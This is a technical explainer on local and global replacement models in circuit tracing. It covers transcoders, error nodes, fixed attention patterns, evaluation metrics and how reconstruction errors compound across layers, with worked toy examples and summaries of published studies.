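# Local and global replacement models in circuit tracing: error nodes, frozen attention and compounding error

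## What a replacement model is and why there are two kinds

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have swapped some components for approximations that are easier to interpret. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, mostly apply the technique to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. The original components compute with thousands of numbers at once, few of which have an evident meaning. The approximations use perhaps a hundred active units per token, and many of these units respond to something people can name, such as Polish surnames or text inside brackets. In circuit tracing, a researcher follows the influence of one unit on another, from the prompt to the predicted token, to explain how the copy arrives at its output. Whether the explanation also holds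 for the original network depends partly on how the researcher built the copy, and there are two main ways to build one.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. A standard layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Writing $h^{\ell-1}$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and leaving normalization aside for the moment,

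$$x^\ell = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^\ell(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad y^\ell = \mathrm{MLP}^\ell(x^\ell), \qquad h^\ell = x^\ell + y^\ell.$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll this recursion in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They show that the stream at any depth equals the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus the outputs of all attention and MLP layers up to that point. Researchers can therefore split the input to any component into contributions from earlier ones.

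Attention carries information between token positions. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head has two parts. The query-key (QK) part compares the current position with the earlier ones and gives each a weight. The table of these weights is called the attention pattern. The output-value (OV) part multiplies the vector $h_s$ at each position $s$ by fixed matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, then adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The head's output at position $t$ is therefore $\sum_s A_{ts} W_O W_V h_s$, where $A_{ts}$ is the weight on position $s$. The weights depend nonlinearly on the input, but once they are fixed, the output is linear in the vectors, so doubling the vectors doubles the output.

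An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance), and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the neurons. Transformers also contain normalization steps, which divide a vector by a measure of its size before a component uses it. The divisor depends on the input, so normalization is also nonlinear, but for any one input the divisor is a fixed number.

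### From neurons to transcoders

Studying an MLP neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so has to give them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features with no overlap also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. In either case, a better set of units may exist in the same space, and researchers can try to learn it from data.

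A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for a single vector of activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions, far more than the vector has entries, and reconstructs the vector from a few of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation (zero for most features on most inputs), $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

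SAEs describe what is present at a point in the network, but not the computation between two points. Suppose a researcher finds one SAE feature before an MLP and another after it, and wants to know how the first affects the second. The effect passes through all the MLP's neurons, and its strength changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that is important to a later feature on one input. Testing that input alone doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames would still activate it in other text.

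Their remedy is the transcoder, a wide and sparsely active layer that learns to predict the output of an MLP from its input. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each layer has its own encoder and decoder:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\ell a^\ell + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^\ell.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $a^\ell$ is the activation of one feature. A row of the encoder matrix determines how strongly the feature responds to the input, and the matching column of the decoder matrix is the vector it adds to the output. Training minimizes $\|y^\ell - \hat y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \|a^\ell\|_1$, so a larger $\lambda$ reduces feature activity at the expense of accuracy. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features from one such transcoder and 50 features from a comparable SAE, without knowing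 which model each came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature read from the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained at the AI company Anthropic has the equations

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

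JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. Each MLP's reconstruction now uses features from its own layer and all earlier ones, and training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) notes, for image models, that a PLT is the special case without any decoders for which $\ell' \neq \ell$. The extra decoders make a CLT much larger, since a network of $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoders instead of $L$. However, a CLT can represent a feature once where a set of PLTs would have to repeat it layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features in the PLT version, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer.

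### Why the effects between features become linear

Take a feature $s$ with decoder vector $d_s$ and a feature $t$ in a later layer with encoder vector $e_t$. Before its threshold, the input to $t$ is the dot product of $e_t$ with the residual stream. The stream is a sum, and one of its terms is $a_s d_s$, so $s$ contributes

$$a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

If $a_s$ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5, and doubling $a_s$ doubles it. The dot product depends only on trained weights, so it is the same on every input. With a CLT, $d_s$ becomes the sum of the vectors that $s$ writes at its own layer and at the layers between it and $t$. Contributions through an attention head also include the attention weight and the matrices $W_O W_V$ as factors, and all contributions are divided by the normalization divisor. Contributions stay linear in $a_s$ as long as the researcher holds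 attention patterns and divisors constant.

A transcoder has a nonlinearity of its own, but Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that this nonlinearity is inside units that people can interpret. A dense tangle of neurons no longer separates one interpretable feature from the next. The linearity covers only a single step, from the activation of one feature to the input of another, so an effect that runs through several features can still stop if one of them falls below its threshold.

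### Measuring the fit

Four quantities recur in work on transcoders. Two describe the transcoder itself. Reconstruction error is the squared difference between $y^\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$, usually as a fraction of the variation in $y^\ell$, and L0 is the average number of active features per token. The other two describe the behavior of the whole network after the substitution. KL divergence compares the original's next-token probabilities $P$ with the substitute's $Q$, as $\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, and is zero when they agree. Cross-entropy increase is how much the substitution raises the network's average loss when predicting real text.

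A transcoder that reconstructs MLP outputs well doesn't necessarily preserve the network's predictions well. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) skipped the learned dictionary and kept only the most active neurons of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. On its own this worked badly, in line with what Ameisen and colleagues had reported for neurons. Adding one trained linear map to the pruned output brought KL divergence below that of transcoders, although reconstruction error remained much higher. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to make little difference to the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 open transcoders and found that in late layers roughly half of the active features closely match single neurons.

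This seriously challenges the view that neurons are the wrong unit, but it doesn't make transcoders redundant. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that fire on particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature did so for 75.6% of the phrases and the best neuron for almost none. The idea of a replacement model doesn't depend on which unit is better, because researchers can also build one from sparsified neurons, an option Ameisen and colleagues mention.

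### Two ways to use the substitute

A global replacement model replaces the MLP output at every layer with the transcoder's reconstruction. It can run on any text a researcher supplies and uses nothing from the original model's run. Attention works as usual, but on a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have already altered, so errors can grow from layer to layer. With their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of test prompts.

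A local replacement model is built for one prompt. The researcher first runs the original network on that prompt and records its attention patterns, normalization divisors and MLP outputs. The local model uses the recorded patterns and divisors as constants. It also adds a constant error term, $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, at each layer and token position, so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt. It can use any kind of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues used CLTs, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds its local models from PLTs. Researchers usually study an attribution graph of the local model, in which the nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and the edges are the linear effects between them.

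A global replacement model has to work unaided, while a local one is corrected with error terms and studied in its corrected form. Ameisen and colleagues chose correction for their graphs because they wanted to understand the original network, so the copy should stay as close to it as possible. That is reasonable, but it means that evidence for a local model's features has to come from somewhere other than its output. The error terms make up any shortfall, so the model gives the right token however poor its transcoders are. A global model can fail, so when it predicts the right token, its features have carried enough information to do so.

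### Where the two models came from

The practice of keeping the errors predates the term "replacement model". The March 2024 preprint of *Sparse Feature Circuits* reported that SAE errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues kept these errors as nodes in the graph alongside the features. In the later conference version, they found that removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the network, while removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

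*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, objects that error nodes favor bad dictionaries. The less an SAE captures, the more information passes through its error node, and the fewer features a circuit appears to need. The report accepts that the combined errors of many SAEs nearly destroy a network's performance, and that error nodes solve this problem. The project instead used only a few SAEs, placed at intervals along the residual stream, and no error nodes.

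Researchers began using transcoders for circuit analysis in the same year. Dunefsky and colleagues traced contributions backwards from a chosen feature on a given prompt, keeping the strongest at each step. They split each contribution into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not. Ge and colleagues built a similar linear graph for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with attention scores fixed. They included SAE errors as "uninterpretable leaf nodes", then removed them before searching for circuits.

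In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues named these two lines of work as the closest to their own. They added cross-layer features, kept the error nodes in the graph, and explicitly presented the two models as a pair. They call the global version "the replacement model" and the other "the local replacement model".

The word "global" has several meanings in this literature. In the title of Ge and colleagues' paper, it seems to refer to circuits that run all the way to the network's output, as opposed to local circuits that end at an intermediate feature. The "global weights" of Ameisen and colleagues are connections between features that hold regardless of the prompt. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses a local score that evaluates attribution graphs node by node and a global score that follows whole paths from input to output, but both describe the graph of a single prompt. A global replacement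 model is global in the sense that it runs on any input without help from the original model.

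## Building a replacement model that runs on its own, and scoring it

Researchers build a global replacement model by training transcoders on the original network's activations and substituting them for its MLPs. The model then runs on its own, with nothing correcting its errors along the way, so researchers can score it by comparing its output with the original network's.

### From recorded activations to a forward pass

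Researchers first run the original network on a large body of text and record, at every layer and token position, the vector $x^\ell$ that enters the MLP and the vector $y^\ell$ that leaves it. These pairs are the training data for the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues shuffled them token by token because training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. They trained the largest CLT for their 18-layer model on about 3 billion tokens, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, on about 16 billion.

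The researcher also has to decide how many features should be active per token. A sparsity penalty controls this number only indirectly, while a TopK activation function sets it directly by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the options on GPT-2 in August 2025. JumpReLU with a penalty worked best for CLTs but needed careful tuning. TopK needed less tuning but tended to leave many features that never activated.

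Once the transcoders are ready, the researcher replaces every MLP output with its reconstruction and runs the network forward. Tildes mark quantities that belong to the replacement model. For a CLT, each layer computes

$$\tilde x^\ell = \tilde h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^\ell(\tilde h^{\ell-1}), \qquad \tilde a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell \tilde x^\ell), \qquad \tilde h^\ell = \tilde x^\ell + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \tilde a^{\ell'}.$$

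The pass starts from the same token embeddings as the original model, so $\tilde h^0 = h^0$. Each attention head recomputes its attention pattern from $\tilde h^{\ell-1}$, and the normalization steps recompute their divisors. The original model's output layer then turns the last residual stream into next-token probabilities.

The equations are almost the same as those used in training, except that the encoder's input is no longer $x^\ell$ from the original network but $\tilde x^\ell$, which contains the reconstructions from earlier layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe these inputs as "off-distribution" because the CLT never received anything like them in training.

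### A two-layer example

A small network is enough to work through the whole procedure by hand. Its residual stream is a single number, and it has two MLPs and no attention or normalization. Each MLP computes $0.5x$ and adds the result to the stream. An input of 2 becomes $2 + 1 = 3$ after the first MLP and $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$ after the second.

Each transcoder has one feature. The feature in transcoder 1 has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and decoder weight 0.8. The feature in transcoder 2 has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ and decoder weight 1.2. When the two transcoders run on their own on the input 2, the first feature's activation is 1, so transcoder 1 adds 0.8 and the stream becomes 2.8. Transcoder 2 receives 2.8, so its feature's activation is 0.8 and it adds 0.96.

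| | Original network | Replacement model, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 2 |
| Output of layer 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Stream after layer 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Output of layer 2 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| Stream after layer 2 | 4.5 | 3.76 |

The replacement model's final value is 0.74 (about 16%) below the original's, partly because transcoder 2 received 2.8, while the original's second MLP received 3.

### Choices and what they cost

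The largest decision is what to put in place of the MLPs. PLTs are the simplest learned option. Each one depends only on its own layer's inputs and outputs, so a researcher can train them separately and in any order. The layers of a CLT have to train together because several of them contribute to each reconstruction, and the extra decoders need a lot of memory. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Meta's open model Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and about a billion parameters. With 65,536 features per layer and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, the CLT's encoders and decoders have about 20 billion parameters, while PLTs with the same number of features per layer would have about 4 billion.

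Training that CLT on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Draye and colleagues stored the recorded activations at lower precision and compressed them, which reduced the space needed from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Google's Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 H100-hours, and that training one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,844. A CLT only has to be trained once and can then be used on any number of prompts.

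Each CLT feature takes more resources, but CLTs need fewer features, so they aren't necessarily less efficient overall. At a fixed training budget, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better than PLTs on some measures and comparable on others. Lindsey and colleagues matched the two by parameter count, giving the PLTs four times as many features per layer. CLTs still generally scored better, although PLTs were "not dramatically worse". Their comparison used the replacement score, which, despite its name, describes the attribution graph of a local model, so it is only indirect evidence of how the two would perform on their own.

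Researchers can improve a PLT with less compute by adding a skip connection, a linear map from the MLP's input straight to the reconstructed output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders disturb a network's predictions less than ordinary transcoders do and have features that are easier to interpret. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections lowered reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score. They suspect that the skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers. The option that takes the least compute is to keep the MLP's own neurons and set the weakly active ones to zero, which requires no training.

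The researcher must also choose which components to replace. Most replacement models leave attention in its original form. The research group OpenMOSS builds what it calls Complete Replacement Models, which substitute interpretable units for attention as well as MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now offers graphs built from them. Replacing more components makes more of the network readable, but it requires more training and adds sources of error. A replacement model's score is therefore hard to judge unless readers know which components it replaces.

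Finally, the training objective can be layerwise or end-to-end. Layerwise training fits each reconstruction to the corresponding MLP output and needs only the recorded activations. End-to-end training adjusts the transcoders to reproduce the network's final predictions, so the network has to run at every training step. Lindsey and colleagues found that finishing with end-to-end training lowered the replacement model's KL divergence but did not raise its replacement score. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that methods trained end to end are less robust than their own when test conditions differ from those in training.

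### What the scores measure

Three common scores for a replacement model that runs on its own are KL divergence, cross-entropy increase and top-1 agreement, which is the share of test positions where the replacement and original models have the same most likely next token.

The toy network can illustrate all three if we treat its final number as $z_A$, the logit of a token A, which is the score that the output layer converts into a probability. Suppose the only other token, B, has a logit $z_B$ that depends on the prompt but is the same in both models. The probability of A is then $1/(1+e^{-(z_A - z_B)})$, where $z_A$ is 4.5 in the original model and 3.76 in the replacement model.

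| Logit of B | Probability of A, original | Probability of A, replacement | Same top token? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.44 | No | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | Yes | 0.010 |

The error in the residual stream is 0.74 in both rows, but it changes the top token only in the first, where the original model's top tokens were nearly tied. The same transcoders will therefore show high agreement on a test set where most top tokens lead by a wide margin, and do badly on one made up of near-ties. Top-1 agreement also gives no partial credit, so a replacement model that ranks the original model's top token a close second scores the same as one that produces nonsense.

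KL divergence detects differences that top-1 agreement misses, such as the fall from 0.97 to 0.94, but it too varies with the prompt. Cross-entropy increase also depends on which token actually comes next in the text. In the first row, if the next token is A, the substitution raises the loss by 0.35. If it is B, the loss falls by 0.39, because the replacement model gives B a higher probability than the original does. The average of these two changes, weighted by the original's probabilities, is 0.067, which is exactly the KL divergence. Cross-entropy increase is thus a sensible measure of lost ability when averaged over a large body of text, but on a single prompt it can be negative even when the replacement model differs greatly from the original.

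Researchers usually calculate reconstruction error by giving each transcoder the original model's activations, so it measures the transcoders separately rather than running together. They also tend to average it over layers, which can hide layers that are reconstructed poorly. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, one cross-layer transcoder (CLT) explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers of an image model, but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. A replacement model running on its own depends on those middle layers too.

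### Half of the predictions on a demanding test

Ameisen and colleagues report the best-known score for an unaided replacement model, 50% top-1 agreement. They used their 18-layer research model, which has no MLP in its first layer, so the CLT has 17 layers. They trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million total features, and the largest reached 50%.

The test prompts were short extracts from the Pile, a public collection of text, with the books removed. Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts at random and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with a probability below 80%. The probability limit was meant to remove "boring" tokens. In one extract, the next word after "the optical fiber 104 is optically" is "coupled". In another, about a student staying to work in a lab, the next word after "over the" is "summer".

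The original model is right on every prompt in the filtered set, so agreeing with it is the same as predicting the correct token. The original's accuracy on this set is 100% by construction, and the replacement model's is 50%. The two filtering conditions probably push the score in opposite directions. Dropping confident predictions removes easy agreements, as it would in the toy example, where the 80% limit would exclude the prompt on which the models agree. Dropping incorrect predictions removes many cases where the original had low confidence and a small error could easily have changed its top prediction. The 50% can't be converted into a rate for ordinary text without running the test again. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues nevertheless gives the figure as agreement on about 50% of prompts from the Pile, which sounds like a rate for unselected text.

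Agreement rose as the CLTs grew, and CLTs did better than PLTs with the same total number of features. This comparison favors CLTs because they have many more parameters per feature, but the results at equal training compute suggest that the extra parameters don't fully explain the difference.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested thresholded neurons, setting every neuron below a chosen activation to zero and repeating the test over a range of cutoffs. A higher cutoff leaves fewer active neurons, which are easier to interpret, but discards more of the MLP's output. For a fair comparison, they marked the cutoff at which neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features on automated tests. Across their measures of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, CLTs did better than PLTs, and both did much better than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski later added a trained linear map to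 the pruned neurons, which then did better than PLTs on KL divergence.

On the 18-layer model, the 10-million-feature CLT had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with 88 features active per token. It recovered almost nine-tenths of the MLPs' output, but replacing the MLPs with it still lost half of the correct predictions. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, was less accurate and less sparse, with an error of 21.7% and 235 features active per token.

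Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere in the computation can severely degrade the result. If a feature in an early layer is missing, for example, the later features and the prediction that depend on it can fail too. They contrast this with "softer" metrics, which measure the share of influence in an attribution graph that comes from error nodes and so give partial credit. When the unaided model fails, the score doesn't show whether one layer is bad or many are slightly inaccurate. The 50% result doesn't mean that half of the CLT's features are faulty.

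Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a similar result on a smaller network. It describes a CLT for GPT-2 Small with 589,824 features across 12 layers, trained on 100 million tokens. The CLT reached 59% token accuracy with 79 features active per token, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's earlier result. The networks and evaluations differ, so the nine-point gap doesn't show that Goodfire's CLT is better, but the replication makes it less likely that the 50% was peculiar to Anthropic's private model.

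### Replacing MLPs in an image generator

An image generator has no next token to compare, so researchers need another score. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built local and global replacement models for FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion model that turns a written prompt into an image. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in four steps, running the same transformer each time. The transformer works on a latent, a compressed form of the image, which a separate decoder then converts into pixels.

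The transformer begins with 19 blocks that process text and image in separate streams, each with its own MLP, followed by 38 blocks that process the streams together. Mazur and colleagues trained PLTs for both streams in the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, with 49,152 features each. They left out the 38 later blocks because including them would have taken too much compute. The last three two-stream blocks also kept their own MLPs, so the full replacement model left 41 of the generator's 57 blocks unmodified.

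Each transcoder's normalized error was between 0.001 and 0.011 in the text stream and between 0.04 and 0.30 in the image stream. Mazur and colleagues attribute the difference to the text MLPs doing less, since they mostly carry the prompt's content forward. Small errors could build up over 16 blocks and four steps, so low error in each transcoder didn't establish that they would work together. To test this, the team substituted all 32 transcoders at once, without error terms and with attention and normalization unchanged, and generated images for 512 prompts.

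Before decoding, they compared the final latents with the original network's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They ran the same comparison for the local replacement model, which they built for one denoising step at a time while the original network handled the other three.

| Model | Steps replaced | Mean cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
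| Full replacement, no correction | All four | 0.784 | 0.479 |
| Local | First | 0.985 | 0.025 |
| Local | Second | 0.998 | 0.0031 |
| Local | Third | 0.9997 | 0.00054 |
| Local | Fourth | 1.0000 | 0.000079 |

The local model is exact by construction, so the small differences in its rows come from floating-point rounding. The first step has the largest difference because the three steps after it can amplify the rounding error. These rows confirm that Mazur and colleagues implemented the local model correctly, but they don't test the transcoders.

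The first row does test the transcoders, but it exaggerates the gap between the two kinds of model because the full replacement accumulated errors over four steps, while each local model was active for only one. Replacing the MLPs at a single step without correction would give a closer comparison. The score of 0.784 is also hard to judge without a reference point, such as the similarity between images that the original model makes from different prompts and the same starting noise.

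In Mazur and colleagues' examples, the full replacement model kept the overall composition, the positions and outlines of objects, and the style. It differed from the original mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. They conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, which seems fair for features that concern what is in the picture and where, but less so for features that concern fine detail. The 41 unmodified blocks also contributed to every image, so the result is weaker evidence about replacing a whole network than the 50% figure from Ameisen and colleagues, whose CLT replaced every MLP.

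## Why errors compound when every layer is replaced at once

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model lost half of the correct predictions on their test, even though its reconstruction error was fairly low. When a replacement model runs unaided, each transcoder adds its own error to the residual stream, and every later layer takes in that error as part of its input.

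### From one layer's error to the next

Let $d^\ell = \tilde h^\ell - h^\ell$ be the deviation after layer $\ell$, meaning the replacement model's residual stream minus the original's. Write $T^\ell$ for the transcoder as a function, and leave attention aside for the moment, so that the MLP and the transcoder both read the stream as the previous layer left it. The original network adds $\mathrm{MLP}^\ell(h^{\ell-1})$ to its stream, while the replacement model adds $T^\ell(h^{\ell-1}+d^{\ell-1})$. Subtracting one stream from the other gives

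$$d^\ell = \underbrace{d^{\ell-1}}_{\text{inherited error}} + \underbrace{T^\ell(h^{\ell-1}) - \mathrm{MLP}^\ell(h^{\ell-1})}_{\text{fresh error } e^\ell} + \underbrace{T^\ell(h^{\ell-1}+d^{\ell-1}) - T^\ell(h^{\ell-1})}_{\text{response to altered input}}.$$

The residual connection carries the inherited error forward unchanged. The fresh error is the transcoder's error on the original model's activations, which equals the error term of a local replacement model with the sign reversed. The response to altered input is the further change that the inherited error causes in the transcoder's output.

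When the deviation is small, this response is approximately $J^\ell d^{\ell-1}$. Here $J^\ell$ is the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates a small change in each input to the change in each output. The recursion becomes

$$d^\ell \approx (I + J^\ell)\, d^{\ell-1} + e^\ell.$$

For a PLT, $J^\ell = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\ell D^\ell W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell$, where $D^\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for each inactive one.

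The two-layer toy network ended 0.74 short of the original, and this gap has three parts. Transcoder 1 adds 0.8 where the MLP adds 1, so the residual stream is 0.2 too low. On the correct input of 3, transcoder 2 would add 1.2 where the MLP adds 1.5, a further shortfall of 0.3. It actually receives 2.8 and adds only 0.96, which loses another 0.24. The total is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.74. The recursion gives the same result. Transcoder 2 has a slope of 1.2, so the error is $(1+1.2)(-0.2) - 0.3 = -0.74$.

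Only part of the 0.24 is due to transcoder 2. The original second MLP has a slope of 0.5, so it would also have added 0.1 less on an input of 2.8. The other 0.14 arises because transcoder 2 is steeper than the MLP it replaces. Layerwise training compares the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP but not their slopes, so a transcoder can be accurate on the original model's activations and still respond too strongly to a small change in them.

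Shabalin and Piotrowski found a mismatch of this kind in Gemma 3 4B when they compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs. Most of the agreement came from features that each closely match a single neuron. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, which requires no training, matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a transcoder will transform inherited errors as the MLP would.

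The linear approximation describes small deviations well, but the output can change abruptly once many features have switched on or off. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 0.5 and its input drops from 0.51 to 0.49, its activation drops from 0.51 to zero. With TopK, a small deviation can push one feature out of the selected set and bring in another that writes in a different direction.

An attention layer reads the altered stream and copies deviations from one token position to others, and its attention pattern may also change. If $A^\ell$ is the attention layer's Jacobian over all positions, the recursion becomes $d^\ell \approx (I+J^\ell)(I+A^\ell)\,d^{\ell-1} + e^\ell$. In a CLT, features affected by an early deviation also carry it directly to every later layer they write to. A local replacement model cancels $e^\ell$ at every layer, so $d$ stays at zero until a researcher perturbs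 the model.

### How quickly the total grows

Applying the recursion repeatedly, again without attention, gives the deviation after the last layer:

$$d^L \approx \sum_{k=1}^{L} (I+J^L)(I+J^{L-1})\cdots(I+J^{k+1})\, e^k.$$

Each layer's error passes through every later layer, so the total error depends on whether layers tend to shrink or enlarge deviations. Suppose each of 18 layers multiplies the existing deviation by a fixed factor $g$ and adds an error of size 0.02. If all the errors point in the same direction, the total is $0.02\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{17})$. If they are all perpendicular, as unrelated errors in a high-dimensional space nearly are, the squares of their sizes add instead.

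| Effect of each layer on existing deviation | Total, errors aligned | Total, errors perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10% | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Grows it by 10% | 0.91 | 0.24 |

The fresh errors are the same in every cell, so the average reconstruction error is too, but the largest total is about 20 times the smallest. When each layer shrinks deviations by 10%, an aligned total can never exceed 0.2, however deep the network. When each layer grows them by 10%, the first layer's error alone grows from 0.02 to 0.10 by the end, and doubling the depth to 36 layers raises the aligned total to about 6.

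### Three protocols and a controlled comparison

Researchers can separate some of these effects by changing how many MLPs they replace and which inputs the transcoders receive. In the toy network, each protocol produces a different result.

| Protocol | MLPs replaced | What each transcoder reads | Shortfall in the toy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | One at a time | The original's activations | 0.3 for either layer |
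| Clean-input | All | The original's activations | 0.5 |
| Error-propagating | All | The altered stream | 0.74 |

Clean-input evaluation adds up the fresh errors, 0.2 and 0.3. Replacing only the first MLP produces a shortfall of 0.3, which is the first transcoder's error of 0.2 plus a 0.1 drop in the original second MLP's output when it receives 2.8. Replacing only the second MLP also produces a shortfall of 0.3. The two shortfalls sum to 0.6, which is 0.14 less than the error-propagating result. The remaining 0.14 comes from the second transcoder's excess slope acting on the first one's error, and it appears only when both transcoders are in place and the second receives the altered stream.

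Bushnaq and colleagues ran all three protocols on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile. The model's cross-entropy on held-out text was 2.71. They trained PLTs and CLTs with an average of 8, 16 or 32 active features per token, using BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average over a batch instead of the number for each token. All the transcoders had the same end-to-end objective, and the groups differed mainly in the protocol used during training.

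| Protocol used to train the PLTs | Cross-entropy increase under that protocol | Cross-entropy increase under a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four inserted together) |
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |

Even the smaller increases in loss are substantial. The original model finished training with a loss of 2.71. It had reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training compute and 3.02 after 8%, so an increase of 0.13 is equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training compute, and an increase of 0.31 to losing more than nine-tenths.

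The PLTs in the first row show what happens when transcoders that work individually are used together. If the damage only added up, inserting all four would increase cross-entropy by four times the single-layer average, or about 0.52 to 0.76. The actual range is somewhat higher, at 0.56 to 0.99. The comparison is rough, since loss isn't proportional to the size of the deviation, but it suggests that most of the damage in this network was the sum of four separate losses. Errors have little chance to compound over four layers. If deviations grew by 10% per layer and all pointed in the same direction, growth would increase their total by only 16% over four layers, but would more than double it over 18.

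### Layers that learn to correct each other

The other two rows of the table show much larger failures. PLTs trained on clean inputs performed well until they received each other's outputs as input, which more than doubled the loss. PLTs trained on altered inputs had the opposite problem and failed on the exact activations that the original MLPs receive. CLTs showed the same pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that end-to-end training leads the transcoders to compensate for each other's errors. The loss depends only on the final prediction. A transcoder can lower it by copying its MLP more closely, but also by undoing the systematic mistakes of earlier layers, which does not make it a better approximation of its MLP.

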